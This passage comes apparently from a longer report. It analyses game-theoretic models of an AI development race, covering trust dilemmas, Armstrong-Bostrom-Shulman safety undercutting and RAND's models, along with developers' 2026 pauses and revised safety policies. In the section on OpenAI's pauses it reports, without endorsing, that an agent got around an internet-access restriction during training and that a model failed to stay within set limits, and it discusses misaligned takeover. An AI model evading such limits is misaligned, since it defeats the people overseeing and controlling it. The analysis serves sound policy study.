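In the **Trust** world, both countries pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. The same equal countries are in this world when $C$ is between 1.59 and 8.86.

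**Subversion** can arise only if one country is ahead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and $C$ is 2. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard considers the danger worth it, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause, because it remains the favourite and can win safely. It would race only if $C$ fell below 1.35, and then only because the laggard was racing.

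In **Safe Harmony**, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. Equal countries reach it when $C$ is above 8.86. When one country has a lead of 0.2, the threshold falls to 3.56, because the leader pauses anyway and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

Having a clear leader can therefore make restraint easier. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. But Roussel and colleagues leave out the possibility that the laggard attacks, and Katzke and Futerman think a lead would encourage such an attack.

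Roussel and colleagues believe governments may be moving towards restraint because people are more worried about AI than they used to be. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park about AI's dangers. But $C$ is how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of winning, so a government that comes to see superintelligence as both more dangerous and more valuable may be no closer to pausing.

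### A pause that still has a winner

The "pause" in this model would be better called "careful development", since it isn't much like a moratorium. If both countries pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, but without any risk. A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each of two equal countries because each has an even chance of safely dominating the other. Even a country that pauses alone has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival.

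Suppose that pausing meant not building, that a mutual pause left things as they are, still worth 0.5 to each country, and that a country racing alone was certain to get there first. That country would get $0.85 - 0.15C$ by racing, so a mutual pause would be an equilibrium only if $C$ were at least 2.3, a fairly modest increase from 1.6.

The effect on unilateral restraint is much greater. A country that stopped building while its equal rival raced would give up any chance of winning without changing the 15% risk. Racing would therefore always be the better response to a racing rival, however bad losing control would be, and Safe Harmony, the most hopeful of the four worlds, would disappear.

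Roussel and colleagues also say the uncertainty in their model is about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it. If there were a real chance that nobody could, a country that held back would have less to fear from a rival that pressed on.

They acknowledge several other limits. Their game has only two players, who move once and agree about the danger. In a longer game, they expect pausing to be rational only until the benefit of more safety work falls below the benefit of overtaking the rival. They also mention that an American president faces elections every four years, which may make short-term success more attractive to the president than to the country as a whole.

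### An argument from nuclear weapons

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) uses a simpler model in which holding back does mean not building. It answers a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear superintelligence think that building one is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival secretly builds a working superintelligence, it is too late to retaliate. Ash thought countries would therefore race unless the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

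Ash is right that the threat of retaliation wouldn't protect anyone. But a country has a reason not to build a weapon that is likely to destroy the country itself, whether or not anyone retaliates.

In the essay's model, nothing changes if nobody builds, which is worth 0. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth −1. Let $r$ be the risk that the winner loses control, and let this be $k$ times as bad as winning is good. A country that races alone gets

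$$(1 - r) - rk,$$

which is worse than nothing if $r > 1/(1 + k)$. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50%, as Ash said. If it is 9 times as bad, a risk above 10% is enough to make the race a trust dilemma, and if it is 99 times as bad, anything above 1% is enough.

This result depends on how much leaders value victory as well as how much they fear catastrophe. A reader commented that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever rather than die of old age. A leader who thought catastrophe only twice as bad as that prize was good would race alone at any risk of catastrophe below 33%.

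The essay points out that it makes no difference to the type of game how bad losing is. This is correct, but it makes a large difference to how much trust a country needs. In the essay's model, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back is above

$$\frac{1 - r}{rk}.$$

The table gives this minimum when catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good.

| Risk that the winner loses control | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
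|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

A country that puts the risk at 15% should keep racing unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. If losing to the rival were three times as bad as winning was good, the country would need to be 77% confident that the rival would stop. The essay shows that Ash's 50% threshold is higher than a stable agreement requires, but a country near the threshold would still need strong assurance that its rival would stop.

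### RAND's dilemmas

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, reaches a less definite conclusion than its title suggests. It models two countries developing general AI rather than superintelligence. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to safety. In the model, exactly one country is certain to get there first, so the baseline strategy, like Roussel and colleagues' pause, means building carefully rather than not building.

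The first country to succeed gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first falls from a half to $x$. Both countries pay an expected cost $c$ if either accelerates. A country with a cautious rival therefore gains by accelerating only if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left side is the value of a better chance of coming first. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first. The better chance a country gets by accelerating is then worth 2. If the expected loss is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, there is also an equilibrium in which both countries go slowly. A 15% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 14 would be enough to create this equilibrium, since the expected loss is 2.1.

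The result depends on how much better leading is than following. If a country could copy the winner's system cheaply, $A$ and $B$ would be close together and countries would have little reason to hurry. Abraham and colleagues note that following might even be better than leading, in which case the model would lead to quite different recommendations.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which general AI might arrive. Countries can then punish each other, for example by accelerating for ever after the rival first does so. In the example above, an expected cost of 1 makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If we ignore profits made along the way, a country that breaks the agreement gains 2 only if general AI arrives in that round, before its rival has responded, but it bears the expected cost of 1 no matter when general AI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable as long as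 general AI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in the next round.

The threat of punishment therefore works best when the prize is far away and fails when the prize is close, which is also when the danger is greatest.

Commercial profits earned before general AI arrives could drive a race that no country would join for the sake of general AI itself. Suppose the expected cost is 3, so that in a single round either country would lose 1 by accelerating alone. Suppose too that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary profits first. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, an extra profit of just over 0.11 per round is enough to make accelerating worthwhile.

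Another RAND paper, Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds accumulating dangers to everyone, such as misuse and misalignment. The initial prisoner's dilemma is unsurprising, because the first model includes growth and rivalry but no shared catastrophe. Root's later models support the LessWrong essay's point that a large enough shared danger can change the game.

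### If the rival is already racing

David Tan, a finance scholar, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that a shared danger might not deter anyone from racing. He models a race that is already under way. If a rival is going to deploy general AI anyway, a country faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. Only the prize differs between the two choices, so the country races, even if everyone expects to lose from the race on average. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

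Abraham and colleagues' model has the same feature. If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost $c$ whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. In the LessWrong essay's model, racing is also the best reply to racing for any risk below 100%. Tan differs from these models mainly in the starting point. They test whether two countries that have both stopped would stay stopped, while Tan asks whether a country should stop when its rival hasn't.

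Tan's question is closer to the present situation, since developers are already competing. But the danger cancels out completely only if joining the race doesn't add to it. That might be true if the first superintelligence determines the outcome, either by escaping or by preventing anyone from building another. If a second system could also escape, joining the race would create a new danger.

Suppose each superintelligence has an independent 15% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, and that winning is worth +1, losing safely −1, and catastrophe −9. A country that lets its rival build alone has an 85% chance of losing safely and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it expects −2.2. If both build, the chance that at least one system escapes is about 28%. The country then expects −2.5, even if it has an equal chance of winning when neither system escapes. It should therefore hold back although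 its rival is racing. If catastrophe were worth only −3, it should race.

Joining could also increase the danger by making the rival hurry or persuading it not to stop. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out when joining is compared with staying out. Tan's argument is strongest for a small developer that can't influence the others, and weakest for one of two superpowers whose choices affect each other.

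### More than two players

Restraint is harder with more players because everyone has to trust everyone else. If a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries to their own model would make a pause rational in fewer cases.

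Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and classifies AI development as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. One of his five conditions for such a "structural tragedy" is that each player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do. He argues that AI meets this condition and cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about controlling such weapons.

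The drones are good evidence that a war overrides restraint, but they are a poor model of competition to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Ukrainian and Russian drones endanger the other side, and neither army had to worry that building more would lead to its own drones taking over. The case fits competition over ordinary military AI much better.

### When the players disagree about the risk

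The models of Roussel and colleagues and of Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the danger, but real leaders disagree about it. According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI says only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible".

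Suppose that one country puts the risk of losing control at 5% and another puts it at 20%, and that both consider catastrophe 9 times as bad as winning is good. The essay's model gives them these expected payoffs:

| Outcome for the country | Optimist (5% risk) | Pessimist (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

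The optimist has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist has the payoffs of a trust dilemma and would rather hold back if the optimist did too. Since the optimist won't, one optimist is enough to make both race, even though the pessimist expects a one in five chance of catastrophe.

Two countries can end up racing even if neither is an optimist, because each may wrongly suspect that the other is one. If both put the risk at 20%, each should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that the other will hold back too. But if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is secretly an optimist, both will race.

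Talking may not correct this mistake. A country that planned to race would still want its rival to hold back, so it would have good reason to sound worried about the danger. This makes it hard to interpret the head of an AI company warning about AI and then releasing a better model.

Each country may also think that only the other side is careless. Suppose each puts its own risk of losing control at 5% and its rival's at 20%. If the rival races, holding back is worth −2.60, because the careless rival is then certain to build first. Racing is worth −1.05, because it gives the country an even chance of building first and doing so carefully. Fear that the rival will lose control therefore adds to the reason to race, raising the benefit of joining to 1.55, compared with 0.95 for a country that puts everyone's risk at 5%.

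Even so, nobody in these examples wants the race. The optimist loses 0.45 on average when both countries race and nothing when both hold back, so it would gain from an agreement that bound them both. But it would be tempted to cheat, so the pessimist would need some way to detect or prevent cheating. The two countries could agree to stop even if they still disagreed about how dangerous superintelligence is.

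## Does competition wear down developers' caution?

A company can stay in the race and still take precautions, such as testing a model for another month, moving engineers from new products to security, or refusing to train a larger model until it understands the last one. Each precaution takes time or money, and a rival might use the delay to get ahead. If competition makes developers give up these precautions one by one, people could lose control of a system that more careful developers would have kept under control. Premise 2 would then be true partly because of premise 3.

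### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

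A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. When $e = 0$, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster is equally bad for every team in this setup.

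Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety below $s - \Delta$. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost $s - \Delta$, so that is what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth $s(1 - e)$, because the leader's AI works with probability $s$. The runner-up therefore stays behind if

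$$s - \Delta \leq s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, if } s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

If the leader's safety is above $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is its rivals' enmity, the runner-up cuts its own safety to get ahead. The leader then cuts its safety to get back in front, and they continue until the leader's safety has fallen to $\Delta/e$. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader's safety is 1.

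A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 ends up with a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The rival could then overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.2, because it gives the rival a 40% chance of a result worth half as much as winning. The rival therefore gains nothing by cutting safety further.

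| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of this danger comes from the undercutting. Suppose there are only two teams, with the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and the leader promises total safety whatever happens. The runner-up can then win with a safety of just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader loses the race but is no worse off, because an 80% chance of a result worth 0.5 to it is as good as the 40% chance it had before of winning safely. But the leader would be tempted to break its promise, since once the runner-up had settled on 0.8, the leader could win by lowering its own safety from 1 to 0.99.

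The model assumes that a team can guarantee success by taking every precaution, which anyone who accepts premise 2 will doubt. If total safety gave only a 50% chance of success, both of the runner-up's options would be worth half as much, and the leader would still choose a safety of 0.4. Competition would then cut the chance that the leader's AI works from 50% to 20%, the same proportional drop as from 100% to 40% in the original model.

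### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. The larger $\mu$ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 2:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability is public |
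|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

At both levels of enmity, five teams are usually more dangerous than two, whatever the teams know. A team's cut to safety does harm only if that team wins, and each of five equal teams wins only one time in five, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With $\mu$ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut its safety.

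More surprisingly, information about teams' abilities makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind, while teams that know nothing play safe. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. But developers now publish benchmark results with every new model. Still, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement, and when enmity is low and ability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

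In this model, the harmful information is about capability. Telling a rival about one's precautions may instead help, since a developer that wrongly believes its rival is careless may cut corners needlessly.

### When careless developers spread

Developers also learn from each other's success. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. A careful developer needs $W$ rounds of work to win a prize $B$. A careless one works $s$ times as fast but has a probability $p$ of a disaster in which it loses everything. Some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

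If the prize is close, it matters far more than anything developers earn along the way. Two careful developers share it, so each earns $B/2W$ per round on average. Two careless developers finish sooner, and each earns $(1 - p)sB/2W$. Both therefore do better by being careful if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, which is worth $(1 - p)sB/W$ per round, and the careful one gets almost nothing. Careful developers will tend to take over the population only if they earn more in total than careless ones from one race against each type:

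$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1 - p)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad \text{that is, if } p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

| Speed of a careless developer | Both do better if careful when the risk is above | Careful developers spread when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

If careless developers work one and a half times as fast as careful ones and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though developers as a group would be better off being careful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think rules are needed there. Above 78%, careful behaviour spreads without rules. Below 33%, rules that made everyone careful would do harm, because developers gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. With more than two teams in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where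 careful behaviour spreads by itself disappears.

If the prize is a long way off, however, careful developers usually do well, because ordinary earnings matter more and a careless developer loses those earnings whenever someone catches it. If the risk of disaster is small, they may even be too careful, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would make developers better off.

These findings are a poor argument against regulating superintelligence. In the main model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, and Han and colleagues measure social welfare by developers' average earnings. They also study disasters that hurt the other racers, but they leave out harm to people outside the race. A 30% risk may be acceptable to a company that could lose its investment, but it would be outrageous if the disaster killed the company's customers. The case against regulation is more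 convincing for ordinary AI products that fail in limited ways.

The dilemma zone is harder to dismiss, since counting harm to outsiders would only give society more reason to want careful developers. The model also shows why small penalties don't work near the end of a race. In one simulation, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so a careful developer that won the whole prize would earn 100 per round from it. The market that developers share is worth only 4 per round, so a careless developer that loses one round's sales when it is caught has hardly any reason to change.

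### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to support Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it for alignment. In the model, a leader facing an enmity of 0.5 can cut the chance of disaster from 80% to zero by increasing its lead from 0.1 to 0.5.

In the model, though, a leader always spends its whole lead on safety, because winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning by a small one. A real company could use that time to sell a better product or get further ahead. It could also lose its lead before the race ends, if a rival steals its AI model or catches up while it runs tests, and would then have no extra time for safety.

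*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development and reach general AI before anyone else. A racer therefore avoids any rule that might slow it down. To follow Aschenbrenner's plan, a government would need to avoid such rules for years, then accept them when it was closest to general AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration shows little interest in such a change, but any government following the plan would face the same difficulty.

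Promises to set aside resources for safety have already proved unreliable. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the commitment.

The best reason to leave safety work until late is that researchers may learn little about aligning very capable systems by studying weaker ones, and capable systems could do some of the alignment research themselves. If so, a month of safety work near the end of the race might accomplish as much as several months now. That would make a lead more valuable without making the leader any more likely to use it for safety work.

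Even a leader that solved alignment would face other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Besides takeover by a misaligned system, they include world domination by whoever controls an aligned one, preventive war, gradual disempowerment, and repeated disruption that makes society collapse.

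If each of these five dangers has an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Ruling out a misaligned takeover lowers that only to about 19%. They add that the dangers could arise at many stages, some long after the first general AI, so a single burst of safety work just before it is built would not be enough.

The length of the lead also matters. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" for alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A month later he said his own company's lead had been several months. If both estimates are right, even a company that spent its entire lead on safety would fall well short of the extra year or two.

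A country might have a longer lead than a company. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is even larger. But the United States could use that lead for safety only if its own companies slowed down together. Anthropic and OpenAI released their latest flagship models eight days apart, so if either stopped for a year, the other would overtake it long before any Chinese company did.

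### How people behave in races

Models show what rational players would do, but real people may be more or less careful. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate. Drawing on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, they report that racing made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them last.

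This is useful for seeing what players overlook, but weak evidence of how often competition makes developers less cautious. The organisers described patterns from memory and had no comparison group of players without rivals. The game's designers also decided how dangerous cutting corners would be, and players don't risk losing a real company or election by being cautious.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied competition among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. The biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. The projects that looked most important attracted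 more competitors, and scientists completed them faster but produced lower-quality structures.

Projects on important proteins might also have poorer quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first. The link between a project's promise and poor quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that competition caused much of the link.

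This is the best evidence here that competition reduces care, because it comes from thousands of decisions by experts with their reputations at stake. It supports the direction of Armstrong and colleagues' result but doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI. A biologist who rushes gets a worse picture of a protein, and someone else can improve it later. AI developers might themselves lose more by rushing, which gives them a reason to be more careful, but they may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards.

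### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards for more capable models. Other companies soon wrote similar policies. Anthropic's first version divided models into safety levels and committed the company to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined level 4 as fully as it had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that it had revised its system of levels in October 2024, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for level 4.

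This shows that a company can weaken a voluntary promise without much public notice, but not that competition was the reason. The company may have found its first policy impractical.

Two other changes are more clearly linked to rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would publicly announce the adjustment and make sure it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. These conditions could keep standards from falling quickly, but they still let the least careful developer influence the standards of a more careful one.

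In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a developer with no lead takes no safety precautions. The change makes some sense, since a pause by one of several equally advanced companies may achieve little. But safeguards are most likely to be inadequate in a close race, and the new policy no longer requires a pause then.

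Anthropic told investors much the same in the documents for its stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from them that the company will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down alone. He also takes them to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu says the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

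### The pauses of 2026

A month after those documents appeared, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. OpenAI had also stopped some of its work earlier in the year, so developers have held back unilaterally as well as weakened their promises.

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep the model from customers for long. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position either. thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, the quarter of the pause, although Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over that period. He mentions several other reasons for Anthropic's struggles,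 including models that customers disliked, so this doesn't prove that the pause did OpenAI no harm.

In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, until it was confident it had better safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set.

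This was a larger sacrifice because OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product. It had no new flagship model until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and in the meantime Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. But the delay for customers lasted less than seven weeks, and OpenAI avoided selling a model that might have embarrassed it.

Anthropic also held back a model, Mythos, between February and June 2026, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece by a software developer. Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. It kept selling its Opus models. A company that delays a release loses revenue but can still use the model internally to build the next one, so the delay may send customers to rivals without slowing progress at the frontier.

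The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November affects an earlier stage, pre-training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of data. This is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic moved its start for the next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, harder to steal. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

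Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the time lost to the pretraining delay.

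Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for security and safety research if it has found the model safe to use internally. The wait matters because AI is now speeding up AI development, but two weeks is short compared with the months between major models.

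In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If the company were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. By early December, Anthropic hadn't yet begun the training it had put off, so nobody could tell whether a rival had gained from the delay. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which is easier than postponing its own model.

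These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument about competition. Developers in close races did give up time, and at least one product, without waiting for an agreement. But each pause lasted weeks or a few months, much less than the year or two Amodei had in mind. A company can probably pause for six weeks without losing its customers and staff to rivals, but that doesn't show it could pause for a year.

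### When caution pays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says competition can also make developers more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When researchers choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

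In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would mean that safety slows a team down less. Suppose a careful team attracts better researchers, so that each unit of safety reduces its speed by only half a unit. The runner-up would then have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, and the leader's safety would be $2\Delta/e$ instead of $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

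Such rewards go to precautions that outsiders can see, which may not be the ones that work. thezvi worries that job applicants praise Anthropic's practices because they hope to fit in there. His larger objection is that Anthropic competes on speed as well as safety. Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence on others and also speeds up the field. If even the best company's safeguards are inadequate, as thezvi believes, rivals that copy both its safeguards and its speed could leave everyone worse off.

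Sceptics think the pauses serve commercial ends. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, included "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people were reading Amodei's first essay in September. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that the company had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing. In November the delay was presented as an example of responsible leadership, and the products that would bring in money that quarter had arrived on time.

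Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches admits that the essay may have had little to do with this, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day. Other critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants to write rules that protect it from competitors. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025. A newly listed company with billions in cash can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a small laboratory trying to catch up.

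There are good reasons to believe the delay is real. A company takes a legal risk if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But part of the work also protects valuable property. Any company that feared theft of a product worth billions might improve its security before building the next one, whatever it thought about superintelligence. The delay is therefore better evidence that caution can serve a company's commercial interests than that Anthropic would be cautious against its own.

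A company's motive for being careful matters little for avoiding a disaster. If safety helps it recruit staff, protect its models or impress investors, competition will produce some safety. The danger is greatest when the most useful precaution, such as abandoning a training run because the model's aims look wrong, is expensive and outsiders can't see it.

Outsiders can't check much of the present delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see the day it begins. It adds that the essay doesn't say who will check that staff follow the 14-day rule. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone. He has promised to extend the delay if the safeguards aren't good enough by January, but Anthropic will decide whether they are.

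## What "unavoidable" could mean, and whether technologies can be refused

Whatever Anthropic decides in January, its delay won't prevent superintelligence if another company goes ahead and builds it. People who call loss of control unavoidable often start from this fact, but "unavoidable" can mean at least four things:

- **Eventual arrival.** Given enough time, someone will build a superintelligence.
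- **Futility of stopping alone.** No developer or country can prevent it by holding back while others continue.
- **No workable agreement.** No agreement that the rivals could reach and keep would prevent it.
- **Failure in practice.** Whether or not people could prevent it, they won't.

Stopping alone can be futile even where an agreement would work. One fishing boat that stays in port won't save the fish if the rest of the fleet goes out, but a quota for the whole fleet might. Predicting that people won't stop is also different from claiming that they can't. A doctor, for example, can be sure that a patient won't give up smoking without thinking that he is unable to.

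Showing that stopping alone is futile is much easier than showing that no agreement could work, and people often offer evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can't Slow the Race*, Pavan Kushwaha, who runs a cybersecurity company, says that if one player pauses research, another will continue. Kanika Jain, whose company sells AI for telesales, goes further and calls slowing down "nearly impossible under current global incentives", but the only reason she gives is that no laboratory wants to fall behind. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis says that stopping isn't realistic, but he also wants a global safety framework comparable to nuclear governance, which would be hard to achieve if no agreement could work.

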